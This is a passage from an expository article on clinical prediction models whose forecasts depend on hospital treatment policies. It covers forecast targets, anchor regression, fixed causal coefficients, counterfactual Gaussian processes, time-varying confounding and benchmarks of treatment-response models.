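In the invented table above, an asthmatic with pneumonia has an 8% risk of dying in intensive care and a 20% risk elsewhere. The hospital sends 95% of such patients to intensive care. Its staff could ask four questions about this patient's risk, each with a different correct answer.

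| Question | Quantity | Answer | Property required |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the risk under present practice? | $P_\pi(Y=1 \mid x)$ | 8.6% | Neither, while the policy lasts |
| What is the risk without intensive care? | $P(Y[0]=1 \mid x)$ | 20% | Stability |
| What is the risk in intensive care? | $P(Y[1]=1 \mid x)$ | 8% | Stability |
| What would the risk be if only half of asthmatics went to intensive care? | $\sum_a \pi'(a \mid x)\,P(Y[a]=1 \mid x)$ | 14% | Stability of the risk under each action |

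The forecast under present practice is the right one when nobody will use it to choose the treatment. If 1,000 asthmatics arrive and the policy stays the same, about 86 will die. A manager planning staff and beds needs that number, but a model of the risk without intensive care would forecast 200. Van Geloven and colleagues name care planning and psychological support as suitable uses for forecasts under present practice. If the policy changes, the forecast should change too, so stability would be a defect here and someone needs to keep the model up to date.

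In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) agree that causal methods may be unnecessary for a model that only estimates the probability of an event, but warn that a model can influence treatment indirectly. For example, nurses may watch a patient more closely after seeing a high score, even if the hospital introduced the score only for planning.

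Deciding whether to start a preventive treatment requires an estimate of the patient's risk without it. Family doctors in the UK use a model called QRISK3, which estimates the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, when they consider prescribing statins. As van Geloven and colleagues explain, a patient whose risk without statins is low does not need them, however well they work, so an estimate of that risk can be enough to decide. Likewise, a poor outlook even with a treatment may be reason enough not to start it. But the developers of QRISK3 ignored statins that patients began taking during the follow-up period, so a patient may appear to be at low risk because similar patients later took statins.

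*Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual scenario* (2026) points out that new treatments can also change competing risks (other events that may happen first, such as death from another cause), which further complicates estimating the risk without treatment. Even the share of patients who live long enough to develop the disease can then depend on the policy.

A doctor choosing between treatments needs to know the risk under each of them. A high risk under present practice does not show that more treatment would help. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A high risk of death may mean that ECMO is futile for someone with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a heart transplant, but other high-risk patients may benefit from it.

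Van Geloven and colleagues cite a systematic review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for ECMO patients. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help decide whether to start it. At best, such models estimate the risk with ECMO for the kinds of patients doctors already select for it.

Evaluating a new policy requires the most information. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separates this task from forecasting a patient's course under existing care and from estimating that course under another treatment. The formula in the table uses the new policy's weights and holds if that policy selects patients by their recorded features. Estimating the result also requires overlap for every action the new policy would take. Feng and colleagues mention protocols under which a creatinine level above 3.0, a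 sign of kidney failure, always triggers dialysis. Records from such a protocol contain no evidence about what would happen if doctors waited until the level reached 4.0.

Some uses require robustness but not stability. A research team recruiting the highest-risk patients for a study uses only the model's ranking. A new treatment that halves everyone's risk leaves the ranking intact, but one that helps only asthmatics changes the list of recruits. The team should therefore check the ranking but doesn't need to check that each predicted probability would stay the same.

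### Stating the target in advance

Van Geloven and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers write down the target of a prediction before they train the model. The statement should name the patients for whom the treatment decision is open, when doctors will make it, the outcome and time horizon, and the treatment options. It should also distinguish starting a treatment today from continuing it for years, because their risks can differ. If the model predicts risk under current care, the statement should define that care. They note that current care is often poorly defined, which makes it hard to know what "more aggressive treatment" would mean for a particular patient.

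They also recommend choosing the predictors separately from the confounders. Training may require a detailed medical history to account for doctors' reasons for treating, but the finished model can predict from a few features available at the bedside, so users don't have to enter every confounder.

In a randomised trial, chance determines who gets the treatment, so confounders cannot influence that choice. Van Geloven and colleagues say that trials are the only setting where purely predictive methods may give the risk under each option. But trials are often small and admit only certain patients. If participants stop taking a treatment or drop out, estimating the risk under continued treatment requires causal methods even in a trial.

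Balcarcel and colleagues add that causal models trained on ordinary records need high-quality data and strong assumptions about unmeasured confounders, conditions that some hospitals may not meet. They still rank ignoring treatment as the least desirable approach.

### How far the policy may move

An unstable model may be good enough even for a use that seems to need stability, if the policy will barely change. If the hospital expects to send between 85% and 95% of asthmatics to intensive care, their average risk will stay between 8.6% and 9.8%. That range may be narrow enough for planning, but neither figure is useful for deciding whom to send home, because the risk outside intensive care is 20%.

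Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, discuss a model that uses a biomarker and whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's symptoms, to predict severe dementia within two years. A prescription is a worse sign at a clinic that prescribes the drug only for advanced symptoms than at one that prescribes it early.

Leaving donepezil out would discard useful information, as ignoring a blood test would. Butler and colleagues advise considering how strong the shift is likely to be, because a weak shift may not bias predictions enough to justify a different model, which might need stronger assumptions. They suggest using the stable relationships as a baseline, since these indicate how well a model can perform without relying on anything that varies between clinics.

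In their 2019 paper on shift-stable distributions, Subbaswamy and colleagues worked out the trade-off for linear models with Gaussian noise. They varied one coefficient across *environments*, meaning hospitals, periods or other settings with their own data distributions. In their main example, the coefficient was 5 in the training environment. The stable predictor did not use the association that depended on this coefficient, and its error was the same in every environment. The unstable predictor used the association and was more accurate when the coefficient was within an interval around 5, but its error rose quickly outside that interval.

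The stable predictor sacrifices the most accuracy where the unstable association is strongest. As the coefficient grows, the lowest possible error in that environment falls towards zero, while the stable predictor's error does not change.

Subbaswamy and colleagues then asked which predictor would do better if the future environment were uncertain. They drew 1,000 values of the coefficient from a normal distribution centred on 5, and repeated this with wider and wider distributions. For each predictor they calculated the largest error and the average *regret*, where regret is the gap between the predictor's error and that of the best predictor for the environment. The unstable predictor had the lower average regret when the standard deviation was below 3.1, but its largest error was higher for every distribution they tried.

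With a standard deviation of 3.1, the coefficient is below 1.9 or above 8.1 in about a third of environments, and it has the opposite sign in about one in twenty. An unstable model can therefore do better on average than a stable one even when the future is quite uncertain, though the threshold of 3.1 applies only to this example. A compromise predictor started with the stable predictor and added unstable features for as long as the expected error fell. Below a standard deviation of 3.3, it had the same poor worst case as the unstable predictor, because its rule for adding features depended only on average error.

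The choice between average and worst-case error depends partly on how errors harm the people they affect. The average is a reasonable guide if many small errors matter as much as one large error of the same total size, but the worst case matters more if a large error could kill a patient before anyone noticed that the model had failed. Calculating the average also requires a probability for each possible policy, and hospital managers may have little basis for saying how likely a new guideline is or what it will contain.

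### The bike-rental test

Subbaswamy and colleagues also tested the trade-off on real data, using 17,379 hourly records of weather and bicycle rentals over two years. They compared two random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, at predicting the square root of hourly rentals. The unstable model used all the weather features, and the stable one used only humidity and wind speed, which the researchers had selected by searching across the seasons. They trained each model on one season and tested it on held-out data from that season and on the other three.

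| Mean squared error | Unstable model | Stable model |
|---|---|---|
| Training season, median | 37 | 41 |
| Other seasons, average | 51 | 58 |
| Other seasons, range from lowest to highest | 105 | 35 |

The unstable model was better on average, even in seasons it had not seen, but far worse in the least favourable cases. The stable model's error also varied, so the linear theory's result of constant error did not hold exactly.

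Season is only a stand-in for policy in this test. The data contain no actions whose effects the models had to predict, and no rule for choosing actions changed. Weather and riding habits differ between winter and summer, which can disturb a model in much the same way as a new treatment guideline. But seasons recur within familiar limits, whereas a hospital can adopt a policy that nobody has tried. The search for stable features also used data from all four seasons, and a hospital preparing for an unknown policy would have no data from it. The test therefore shows that the trade-off can occur outside linear models, but its results can't be used to estimate how much performance a medical model would lose in exchange for stability.

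### Guarding against shifts of limited size

A developer does not have to choose between ignoring shifts and withstanding every possible one. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, developed a method for linear models that protects against shifts up to a chosen size. It needs training data from several environments and a variable, the *anchor*, that records where each case came from. Let $r_i$ be the prediction error for case $i$, $n_e$ the number of cases in environment $e$, and $\bar r_e$ the average error there. The method finds the weights that minimise

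$$\sum_e \Big[ \sum_{i \in e} r_i^2 + (\gamma - 1)\, n_e\, \bar r_e^{\,2} \Big].$$

With $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary least squares. A larger $\gamma$ penalises a model that predicts too high in one hospital and too low in another. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that these weights have the lowest worst-case error over shifts that go in the same directions as the differences between the training environments and are up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times as large.

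One of their examples is easier to follow in medical terms. Let $X$ be the dose of a drug, $H$ the severity of the illness, which nobody records, and $Y$ a score for side effects. Two hospitals prescribe average doses one unit above and one unit below the overall mean, so $A$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Both give higher doses to sicker patients:

$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y,$$

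where $H$ and the two noise terms are independent and have a variance of 1. One more unit of the drug raises the score by exactly 1. Ordinary least squares gives the dose a weight of 1.67, because a high dose is also a sign of severe illness. Anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$ gives it a weight of 1.29. Now suppose a new guideline moves the average dose away from the old overall mean. The equations imply the following mean squared errors:

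| Change in average dose | Least squares (1.67) | Anchor regression (1.29) | True effect (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 5.0 |

The model with the true effect has the same error however much the dose changes, but it is the least accurate of the three when the change is small. Anchor regression is the most accurate for changes between about 1.5 and 3.5 units. Its guarantee with $\gamma = 5$ covers changes of up to $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24 units, in either direction. In this example, the same weight of 1.29 also gives the lowest average error if the square of the change averages 5, so it can suit someone who cares about either average or worst-case error.

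Anchor regression makes the forecast more robust, but it does not give the effect of the drug. A doctor who took 1.29 as the effect of one more unit would overestimate the added side effects by 29%. The right weight for choosing a dose is 1, even though it gives a less accurate forecast under most moderate policy changes.

The protection also covers only the kinds of shift that occur between the training environments. In another example, Rothenhäusler and colleagues shifted the hidden variable instead of $X$, as might happen if a hospital began to admit sicker patients. Predictions based on the true effect were then worse than those from least squares or anchor regression, whatever the size of the shift. A causal coefficient protects against changes in how doctors choose the dose, but not against changes in the other factors that affect the outcome.

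Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) ran the largest medical test of the method so far in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, using the records of 400,000 patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China. They expect shifts partly because treatment policies change, and give the example of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, which doctors prescribe to severely ill patients.

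The researchers trained models on some of the databases and tested them on others. One task was to predict a patient's creatinine level a day ahead. In a version of the method that uses decision trees, the anchor penalty reduced squared error by around 1% on four databases and by around 3% on one from a Chinese children's hospital. These gains are valuable despite their size, because for some databases a model trained only on local data would have needed about twice as many patients to match the model with the penalty as to match the one without it.

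For the children's hospital, however, a model trained on fewer than 100 of its own patients did as well as the anchor models trained on the other databases. Even a little data collected after a hospital's policy changes may improve accuracy more than protecting the model in advance. Londschien and colleagues found that a hospital with very little local data does best to use the external model as it is, while one with more data does best to refit that model to its own patients. With plenty of local data, the external data no longer help.

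Choosing $\gamma$ is also difficult, because it should reflect the size of a shift that has not yet happened. The researchers tried leaving out one training database at a time and picking the value that gave the best predictions on it. This usually gave a $\gamma$ between 1 and 4, which suited the databases that resembled one another but was too small for the most unusual ones. The databases differed in patients, equipment and recorded variables as well as treatment policy, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from protection against policy changes.

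### Fixing treatment effects in a clinical model

One common way to predict what a treatment would do is to fix its coefficient at a causal value, often from randomised trials, and estimate the rest of the model from ordinary records. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, examined how much this reduces accuracy. They predicted the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease from the records of 4 million people in the UK.

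The example patient is a 65-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. An ordinary model predicted a risk of 17.7% with blood-pressure medication and 15.3% without it, which is the wrong way round. With the drug's coefficient fixed at a value from published research, the predicted risks were 12.8% with medication and 17.3% without. Fixing the coefficient did very little harm to overall accuracy, as the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 0.1 percentage points in both models.

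The fixed coefficient caused a different problem at the next visit. Suppose the woman takes the medication and her blood pressure falls to 120 within three months. The model now predicts a risk on medication of 11.1% instead of 12.8%, although the earlier prediction already included the benefit of treatment. The model counts part of that benefit twice, once through the drug's coefficient and again through her lower blood pressure. Sperrin and colleagues corrected this by continuing to enter her blood pressure from before treatment.

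That correction becomes impractical when patients might also take statins, lose weight or change their diet. For these cases, the researchers instead set the effects of blood pressure, cholesterol and body mass index to fixed values, and represented each intervention by the changes it would cause in these three. The average gap between predicted and observed risk rose to 0.5 percentage points. For the worst-predicted tenth of people, the gap was at least 1.4 points, compared with 0.1 in the ordinary model. Errors of this size are not trivial, because half of the people in the data were in their mid-thirties or younger, when cardiovascular risk is usually low.

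Only part of this loss comes from using causal values. The researchers also assumed that lowering blood pressure below 120 brings no further benefit, and set similar limits for cholesterol and body mass index. They describe these limits as particularly damaging to the model's fit.

Their reply to the loss of accuracy is a model with two components. An ordinary predictive model estimates the baseline risk at the first visit. A causal component then adjusts it for changes in the risk factors since that visit. In its simplest form, on the log-hazard scale,

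$$\text{risk score} = b(m_0, z) + \beta^{\top}(m - m_0),$$

where $m_0$ and $m$ are the blood pressure, cholesterol and body mass index at the first visit and now, $z$ stands for features that treatment cannot change, such as age, and $\beta$ contains the fixed causal effects. The average gap between predicted and observed risk fell back to 0.1 percentage points. The woman's baseline risk was 16.9%. Medication that brought her blood pressure down to 120 would lower it to 10.7%, and statins would lower it to 12.6%.

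The baseline can still depend on the data-collection policy, because it may use a patient's current medication as a sign of unrecorded illnesses. If prescribing habits changed, the fixed effects in $\beta$ could stay the same, but the baseline would need rechecking and perhaps re-estimating. The model is therefore stable in its estimated effects of changes in risk factors, but not necessarily in its absolute risks.

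The accuracy figures for the causal models also depend on the fixed effects being correct, because the researchers used the same effects to construct the outcomes that patients would have had under each treatment strategy. A check without this assumption suggested that the two-component model was miscalibrated. However, the check gave extreme weights to a small number of patients and got the direction of the treatment effects wrong, so it could not establish how accurate the model was either.

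Sperrin and colleagues recommend the simpler fixed-coefficient models when there are only a few treatments with known effects. They would use the two-component model only if its gain in accuracy is substantial and matters for the decision, because clinics would have to keep each patient's first-visit measurements and use them in every later prediction.

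## Training a risk model that does not depend on past treatment decisions

Sperrin and colleagues could take treatment effects from published research. If no trial has measured an effect, a model has to learn it from records of ordinary care. Schulam and Saria (2017) designed a model that learns effects from such records, but whose predictions do not depend on the treatment policy in use when the records were made. They described it in *What-If Reasoning with Counterfactual Gaussian Processes*, an early version of their paper on reliable decision support.

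### From recorded outcomes to potential outcomes

For a single treatment decision, the method needs the two assumptions introduced earlier. *Consistency* equates the recorded outcome with the potential outcome for the action taken. *No unmeasured confounders* makes the action independent of the potential outcomes among patients with the same recorded features:

$$Y = Y[a] \ \text{ if } A = a, \qquad\qquad Y[a] \perp A \mid X = x.$$

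Together they link the quantity a doctor needs to the records:

$$P(Y[a] \mid X=x) = P(Y[a] \mid X=x, A=a) = P(Y \mid X=x, A=a).$$

The first equality follows from the absence of unmeasured confounders. Once we know $x$, the action carries no further information about $Y[a]$, so we can condition on it without changing the probability. The second equality follows from consistency, which lets us replace $Y[a]$ with $Y$. We can estimate the last expression from records.

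Feng and colleagues list ordinary ways the independence assumption fails. Doctors may act on an informal impression of frailty, a family's unrecorded wishes, or an unspoken judgement of how ill the patient is.

The derivation also requires overlap. If no patient with features $x$ ever received action $a$, the last expression is undefined, and if very few did, any estimate of it is poor. Overlap is harder to achieve when treatment continues over time. With two yes-or-no treatment decisions a day for five days, there are 1,024 possible plans, so even 10,000 patients spread evenly over them would leave fewer than ten for each plan.

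### A model for irregular records

Hospital staff measure and treat patients at irregular times. If time is continuous, the probability that two patients receive a drug at exactly the same moments is zero. The independence assumption above relies on comparing patients who could have received the same set of actions, so it no longer makes sense as stated.

Schulam and Saria therefore treat each patient's record as a *marked point process*, a random sequence of event times in which each event has a label, or mark. Here the mark contains a measurement $y$, a treatment $a$, or both. Two indicators, $z_y$ and $z_a$, show which of them occurred. The rate at which events with a given mark occur at time $t$ is the product of three parts:

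- The *event model* describes when staff act and whether they measure or treat. It is the overall rate of events, $\lambda^*(t)$, times the probability $p^*(z_y, z_a \mid t)$.
- The *outcome model*, $p^*(y \mid t, z_y)$, describes the value they measure.
- The *action model*, $p^*(a \mid y, t, z_a)$, describes which treatment they choose.

The star means that each part may depend on everything recorded before $t$. The event and action models contain the data-collection policy.

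For a patient followed from time 0 to $\tau$, with events at times $t_1, t_2, \dots$, the log-likelihood is

$$\sum_j \log p^*_\theta(y_j \mid t_j, z_{y,j}) + \sum_j \log p^*(a_j \mid y_j, t_j, z_{a,j}) + \sum_j \log\big[\lambda^*(t_j)\,p^*(z_{y,j}, z_{a,j} \mid t_j)\big] - \int_0^\tau \lambda^*(s)\,ds.$$

The integral accounts for periods with no events. If the outcome model shares no parameters with the other two, an analyst can estimate its parameters $\theta$ by maximising the first sum alone, without modelling how the doctors made their decisions.

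Schulam and Saria use Gaussian processes for the outcome model. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves in which the values at any set of times are jointly normal. Their model has several classes of patient, each with its own typical curve, and adds the effects of past treatments to that curve.

Suppose a drug raises a health marker by 0.5 for two hours, and a nurse records a value of 0.8 one hour after a dose. The counterfactual model compares 0.8 with the patient's underlying curve plus 0.5, so the reading is evidence for an underlying value of about 0.3. In an ordinary model that ignores treatments given after the prediction, the same reading would be evidence for 0.8. If doctors mostly treat patients who are getting worse, the ordinary model will underestimate those patients' decline.

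### The assumptions in continuous time

The consistency assumption is the same in continuous time. Under the continuous-time version of no unmeasured confounders, the timing and type of events and the choice of treatment do not depend on the patient's future potential outcomes, given the recorded history. Measurement times must also be uninformative, as described earlier. This assumption fails if a nurse takes a reading because a patient suddenly looks pale, unless the record already shows the change.

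Schulam and Saria predict outcomes under a treatment plan by working forwards in time. The confounding assumption lets them add the planned treatments to the patient's history. Consistency lets them replace potential outcomes with observed ones, and uninformative timing lets them treat each future value as if someone had measured it. The result has the same form as an ordinary record, so the outcome model can predict from it.

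A causal graph can also express these assumptions. An unrecorded factor may influence the treatments and the timing of events, or it may influence the outcomes, but it may not do both. A shortage of night staff can thus delay treatment without biasing the model, as long as it does not affect patients' health in other ways.

Overlap is not among their stated assumptions, and it requires care in continuous time. Ryalen, Stensrud and Røysland (2026), in *On causal inference with marked point process data*, report that Richard Gill and James Robins conjectured a formula for effects in such data in 2004 but could not prove it. Ryalen and colleagues prove the formula under one set of conditions, which includes a continuous-time form of overlap, and as far as they know theirs is the first such proof. This overlap condition rules out any moment at which a patient's first departure from the treatment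 plan is certain to occur.

A plan never to treat can meet this condition, but a plan to treat at exactly 1 p.m. cannot if recorded treatment times are spread over the day, because nobody in the data is treated at exactly that time. Schulam and Saria's model can still make a prediction for the 1 p.m. plan because it assumes that the effect of a dose depends only on the time since the dose, so that part of the prediction depends on the form of the model. The theorems of Ryalen and colleagues also concern average outcomes in a population, so they do not directly justify predictions for a patient with a particular history.

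### The simulated hospital

In the simulation, each patient has a health marker that staff measure at random times over 24 hours. High values mean good health. Patients fall into three equally common classes. The marker declines in one class, declines and then levels off in another, and stays level in the third. Neither the models nor the simulated doctors under policies A and B have access to a patient's class.

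At each measurement, the policy sets the probability of treatment based on the average marker value over the previous two hours. Policy A makes treatment more likely when the average is low, and policy B makes it more likely when the average is high. For example, when the average is −1, the probability is 62% under A and 38% under B, and when it is +1, these probabilities are reversed.

Policy C multiplies policy A's treatment probability by 0.2, 0.9 or 0.5, depending on the patient's hidden class. At an average marker value of −1, a patient in steady decline has a 12% chance of treatment, and one whose decline will level off has a 56% chance. The class also determines the marker's future course, so it is an unrecorded confounder.

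Schulam and Saria trained an ordinary model and a counterfactual model of the same form on data from each of three policies. They tested all six models on the same patients, who had been treated under policy A until hour 12. At hour 12, each model predicted the marker's level at hour 24, with the counterfactual models assuming no further treatment. The simulator supplied each patient's true course without further treatment, and a patient counted as at risk if the marker ended below zero.

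| Model and training policy | Average change in score from A | Rank correlation with A | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, A | 0 | 1 | 0.853 |
| Ordinary, B | 0.083 | 0.857 | 0.832 |
| Ordinary, C | 0.162 | 0.640 | 0.806 |
| Counterfactual, A | 0 | 1 | 0.872 |
| Counterfactual, B | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.872 |
| Counterfactual, C | 0.128 | 0.562 | 0.829 |

The counterfactual model is highly stable between policies A and B, but the conditions were close to ideal. The model's form matched the simulator, including the number of classes. Both policies gave every patient some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated, and neither based treatment on factors hidden from the model. Policy C changed only the last of these conditions, and the model lost most of its stability.

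The small fall in the ordinary model's AUC between A and B hid much of its instability, and the AUC is even less informative for comparing the two kinds of model. The ordinary model trained under B and the counterfactual model trained under C have almost the same AUC (0.832 and 0.829), but the change from policy A reordered about 7% of patient pairs in the ordinary model and 22% in the counterfactual one. The AUC counts only pairs in which one patient was at risk and the other was not, so it misses reordering within those two groups. Reorderings that correct a mistake can also cancel out, in the AUC, others that introduce one.

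The study measured the stability of the models' scores. Both models had to learn the size of the treatment effect and the typical curve of each class, but the published results do not compare these parameter estimates across policies. Schulam and Saria therefore describe the model's predictions, rather than its parameters, as stable. The evidence covers predictions at one hour of the day, under one plan, for patients with the kind of history that policy A produces.

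### Real patients and the reviewers' objections

Schulam and Saria also applied the model to data from 428 intensive-care patients with abnormal creatinine levels, taken from the public MIMIC-II database. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail and that dialysis removes. The patients had an average of 34 measurements each, and the model included separate effects for three types of dialysis. They trained the model on 300 patients, used 50 to choose between versions and tested it on the other 78.

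The model's average error was 0.39 for predictions up to 24 hours ahead and 0.62 for predictions 24 to 48 hours ahead. These errors were 0.07 and 0.09 higher for a version without treatment effects, and 0.04 and 0.03 higher for a version with treatment effects but only one class of patient.

These errors concern the treatments that the patients received. The researchers also used the model to predict outcomes under alternative treatments. For one patient who was improving on daily dialysis, it predicted no further improvement if the dialysis stopped early. For another who had not improved after 100 hours without treatment, it predicted an improvement with daily dialysis. Both predictions are plausible, but nobody could check them, because each patient's record contains only one course of treatment. Better forecasts of that course do not confirm them either, because information about dialysis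 would improve forecasts even if part of its apparent effect came from the doctors' unrecorded reasons for using it.

A conference reviewer of Schulam and Saria's paper raised this problem with the submitted simulation. The reviewer accepted that the counterfactual model made better predictions, but wanted to see it tested on different treatment plans, such as giving a patient drug A at hour 13, or drug B, or nothing.

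The published paper partly addresses this. Its simulation compares predictions with the true course of patients who receive no drug after hour 12, a plan that none of the training policies followed. But the simulation has only one drug, and the reported scores cover no plan that gives it after hour 12. An error in the drug's estimated effect would therefore show up only indirectly, through errors in the untreated curves. For real patients, the paper compares plans only qualitatively.

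The same reviewer had asked for a graphical model, and the published paper has the causal graph in an appendix. Another reviewer asked how much one needs the counterfactual argument to arrive at the final model. One could write down the same likelihood without it, since training maximises the probability of the recorded data. But the argument is needed to know when a doctor would interpret the model's output under a new plan correctly.

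### Several treatment decisions in a row

*Treatment-Response Models for Counterfactual Reasoning with Continuous-time, Continuous-valued Interventions* (Soleimani, Subbaswamy and Saria, 2017) extended the original approach to continuously varying doses and several related markers. Later researchers replaced the Gaussian process with neural networks that can handle many kinds of measurement. Most of these neural models divide time into regular steps instead of using a marked point process. *Time After Time* (2025) keeps the marked point process but estimates the total outcome of a policy that decides when to treat as well as what to give.

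These models all face a problem when a plan contains more than one decision. Suppose 100 patients look identical on Monday and none receives treatment that day. By Tuesday, 50 have got worse and 50 have got better. Doctors treat 90% of those who got worse and 10% of the others. Without treatment on Tuesday, 40% of the worse group and 10% of the better group would die.

If nobody received treatment on either day, 25 of the 100 patients would die. The 50 patients who actually went untreated on both days include 5 from the worse group and 45 from the better group, and on average 6.5 of them die, or 13%. Using that 13% as the risk without treatment repeats the error from the earlier severity example. Here the records contain the severity, but it did not exist yet on Monday, when the doctor needed the prediction. Researchers call this *time-varying confounding*.

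One remedy is *inverse probability weighting*, which counts each patient in inverse proportion to their chance of receiving the treatment they got. The five untreated patients in the worse group had a 10% chance of going untreated, so each counts as ten, and the weighted death rate is the correct 25%. The drawback is that the weights multiply over repeated decisions, so a patient who received a treatment they had a 10% chance of getting five times in a row would count as 100,000 patients.

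*G-computation* instead works through the stages in turn. It estimates Tuesday's untreated risks of 40% and 10%, then averages them over the conditions that patients reach on Tuesday after going untreated on Monday, which also gives 25%. Schulam and Saria's model does something equivalent, because it predicts the whole future curve jointly and each step of the curve depends on the earlier ones.

*IGC-Net for conditional average potential outcome estimation over time* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2024) sorts the main neural models by how they handle this problem. Recurrent marginal structural networks (RMSNs, 2018) use weighting. G-Net (2021) uses G-computation, simulating every future measurement to take the average. The counterfactual recurrent network (CRN, 2020) and the Causal Transformer (2022) instead train a network to summarise a patient's history in a way that does not reveal which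 treatment comes next. Hess and colleagues argue that this targets the outcome among patients who happened to follow the plan, the 13% in the example. More data would not correct the error, and they call medical use of such models "irresponsible".

IGC-Net performs G-computation without simulating future measurements. It learns to predict the outcome from the situation at the last decision, then uses those predictions as the training targets for the decision before, and so on back to the present. Each stage passes only averages to the next, and these are much easier to learn than the full range of possible futures. However, *DeepBlip* (2025) warns that in G-computation, a model of the wrong form at one step causes errors in the steps that build on it.

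### Results on simulated and real patients

Much of this research relies on a simulator of tumour growth in which patients receive chemotherapy and radiotherapy. Treatment is more likely when the tumour has recently been large, and a parameter $\gamma$ sets how strongly treatment depends on tumour size. At $\gamma = 0$, each treatment is given with probability 1/2, regardless of tumour size.

Hess and colleagues trained seven models at values of $\gamma$ from 10 to 20 and measured their errors two steps ahead. IGC-Net had the lowest error at every value. At $\gamma = 10$ its error was 3.13, compared with 3.34 for RMSNs, the next best. At $\gamma = 20$ it was 3.71, compared with 4.24 for G-Net. IGC-Net's error still grew by 19% over this range, the same percentage as CRN's, although Hess and colleagues describe it as robust to increasing $\gamma$. A correct adjustment removes the bias, but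 it cannot replace the cases that go missing when a higher $\gamma$ makes treatment follow tumour size more closely.

A model's theoretical faults did not predict its error on partly simulated data with 25 vital signs from real intensive-care patients. With 3,000 training patients and predictions six steps ahead, the error was 0.48 for IGC-Net, 0.61 for the Causal Transformer, 1.00 for RMSNs and 1.11 for G-Net. The Causal Transformer has a bias that no amount of data removes, yet it was more accurate than two models without that bias. With a few thousand patients, the noise from extreme weights or long simulations can add more error than estimating slightly the wrong quantity does.

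*OrthoGen* (Garriga, Melnychuk and colleagues, 2026) combines weighting with G-computation and predicts the full distribution of the outcome instead of its average. The combination is *doubly robust*, which means that errors in the estimated treatment policy and the outcome model affect the predictions through their product. If each error shrinks with the number of patients $n$ as $n^{-1/4}$, which is 0.1 for 10,000 patients, their product shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, which is 0.01. This protects against poor estimates of the policy, but not against reasons for treatment that are missing from the records.

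In a simulation with five treatment steps, OrthoGen built on a diffusion model had an error of 0.383, compared with 0.522 for weighting alone and 0.612 for G-computation alone. With normalizing flows, another type of network, G-computation alone had a lower error (0.344) than OrthoGen (0.401). On partly simulated patient data, OrthoGen was the most accurate at every horizon with both diffusion models and normalizing flows.

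With real patients, Garriga and colleagues could score predictions only for those whose treatment matched the plan. Such a test can favour the wrong model. In the example with Monday and Tuesday, 13% of the patients who matched the plan died, so a model that predicted 13% would score better than one that predicted the correct 25%. Garriga and colleagues themselves warn that the two quantities generally differ. Their results on real data therefore show only that the method forecasts well under existing care, which is also all that Schulam and Saria could show with their dialysis patients.

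*Causal Longitudinal Prior-Fitted Networks for Counterfactual Outcome Prediction* (Zare, Zare and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained once on 2.56 million small synthetic problems with varied treatment policies and effects, rather than on a hospital's own data. For a new hospital, the network takes a set of patient records, one patient's history and a treatment plan as input, and predicts the outcome without updating its parameters. On simulators of cancer, HIV and treatment with the blood thinner warfarin, its accuracy was competitive with that of six models trained separately for each task.

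The parameters of this network are trivially stable because no hospital's policy can change them. Its predictions can still depend on the policy through the patient records it receives as input. Testing the stability of these predictions would require comparing them for the same patient using records collected under different policies. The network also relies on the usual assumptions about overlap and recorded confounders, as Zare and colleagues acknowledge.

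### Low error without the treatment effect

The most thorough test of these models supports the reviewer's 2017 objection. In *Beyond Low Error* (November 2026), Zmysłowski, Turner and Dubrawski retested thirteen published models on the tumour simulator at $\gamma = 10$, using two kinds of treatment plan. *Sliding* plans, which many earlier studies had used, give a single dose on one of the next five days. In *random* plans, a coin flip decides whether each treatment is given on each day.

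They also scored a rule called persistence, which ignores the plan and repeats the last observed tumour volume. The table gives the error on the fifth day as a percentage of the volume at which the simulated patient dies.

| Model | Sliding plans | Random plans |
|---|---|---|
| Masked Growth Network | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Persistence | 5.1 | 12.7 |
| Causal Transformer | 7.1 | 3.3 |
| G-Net | 7.5 | 3.3 |
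| CRN | 10.6 | 3.8 |
| RMSN | 20.1 | 25.4 |

Under sliding plans, persistence beat ten of the thirteen published models. A single dose changes little in five days, so the choice of plan accounted for only 5.5% of the variation in tumour volume. The rest came mostly from differences between patients. Under random plans, the choice of plan accounted for 21.5% of the variation, and persistence did worse than eleven of the thirteen models.

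Even random plans can hide a failure to learn treatment effects. The tenth of cases with the largest tumours produced between 84% and 94% of each model's squared error, so the overall score says little about the other nine tenths. Zmysłowski and colleagues therefore also measured how well each model predicted the differences between plans. For each patient, they subtracted the average over all plans from both the predicted and the true volumes, and compared what remained:

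$$\big(\hat V[a] - \operatorname{mean}_{a'} \hat V[a']\big) - \big(V[a] - \operatorname{mean}_{a'} V[a']\big).$$

Suppose two treatment plans lead to volumes of 10 and 20 cm³. A model that predicts 15 cm³ for both is right on average but misses the difference between the plans. A model that predicts 110 and 120 cm³ is 100 cm³ too high for both but gets the difference exactly right. The *contrast error* is the root mean square of the expression above, so it penalises only the first model.

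In each of the five groups with the smallest tumours, which together contain half of the cases, twelve of the thirteen published models had a larger contrast error than a rule that predicts the same volume under every plan. A doctor comparing plans for these cases would have had a smaller error by assuming that all plans were equally good than by using almost any of the models.

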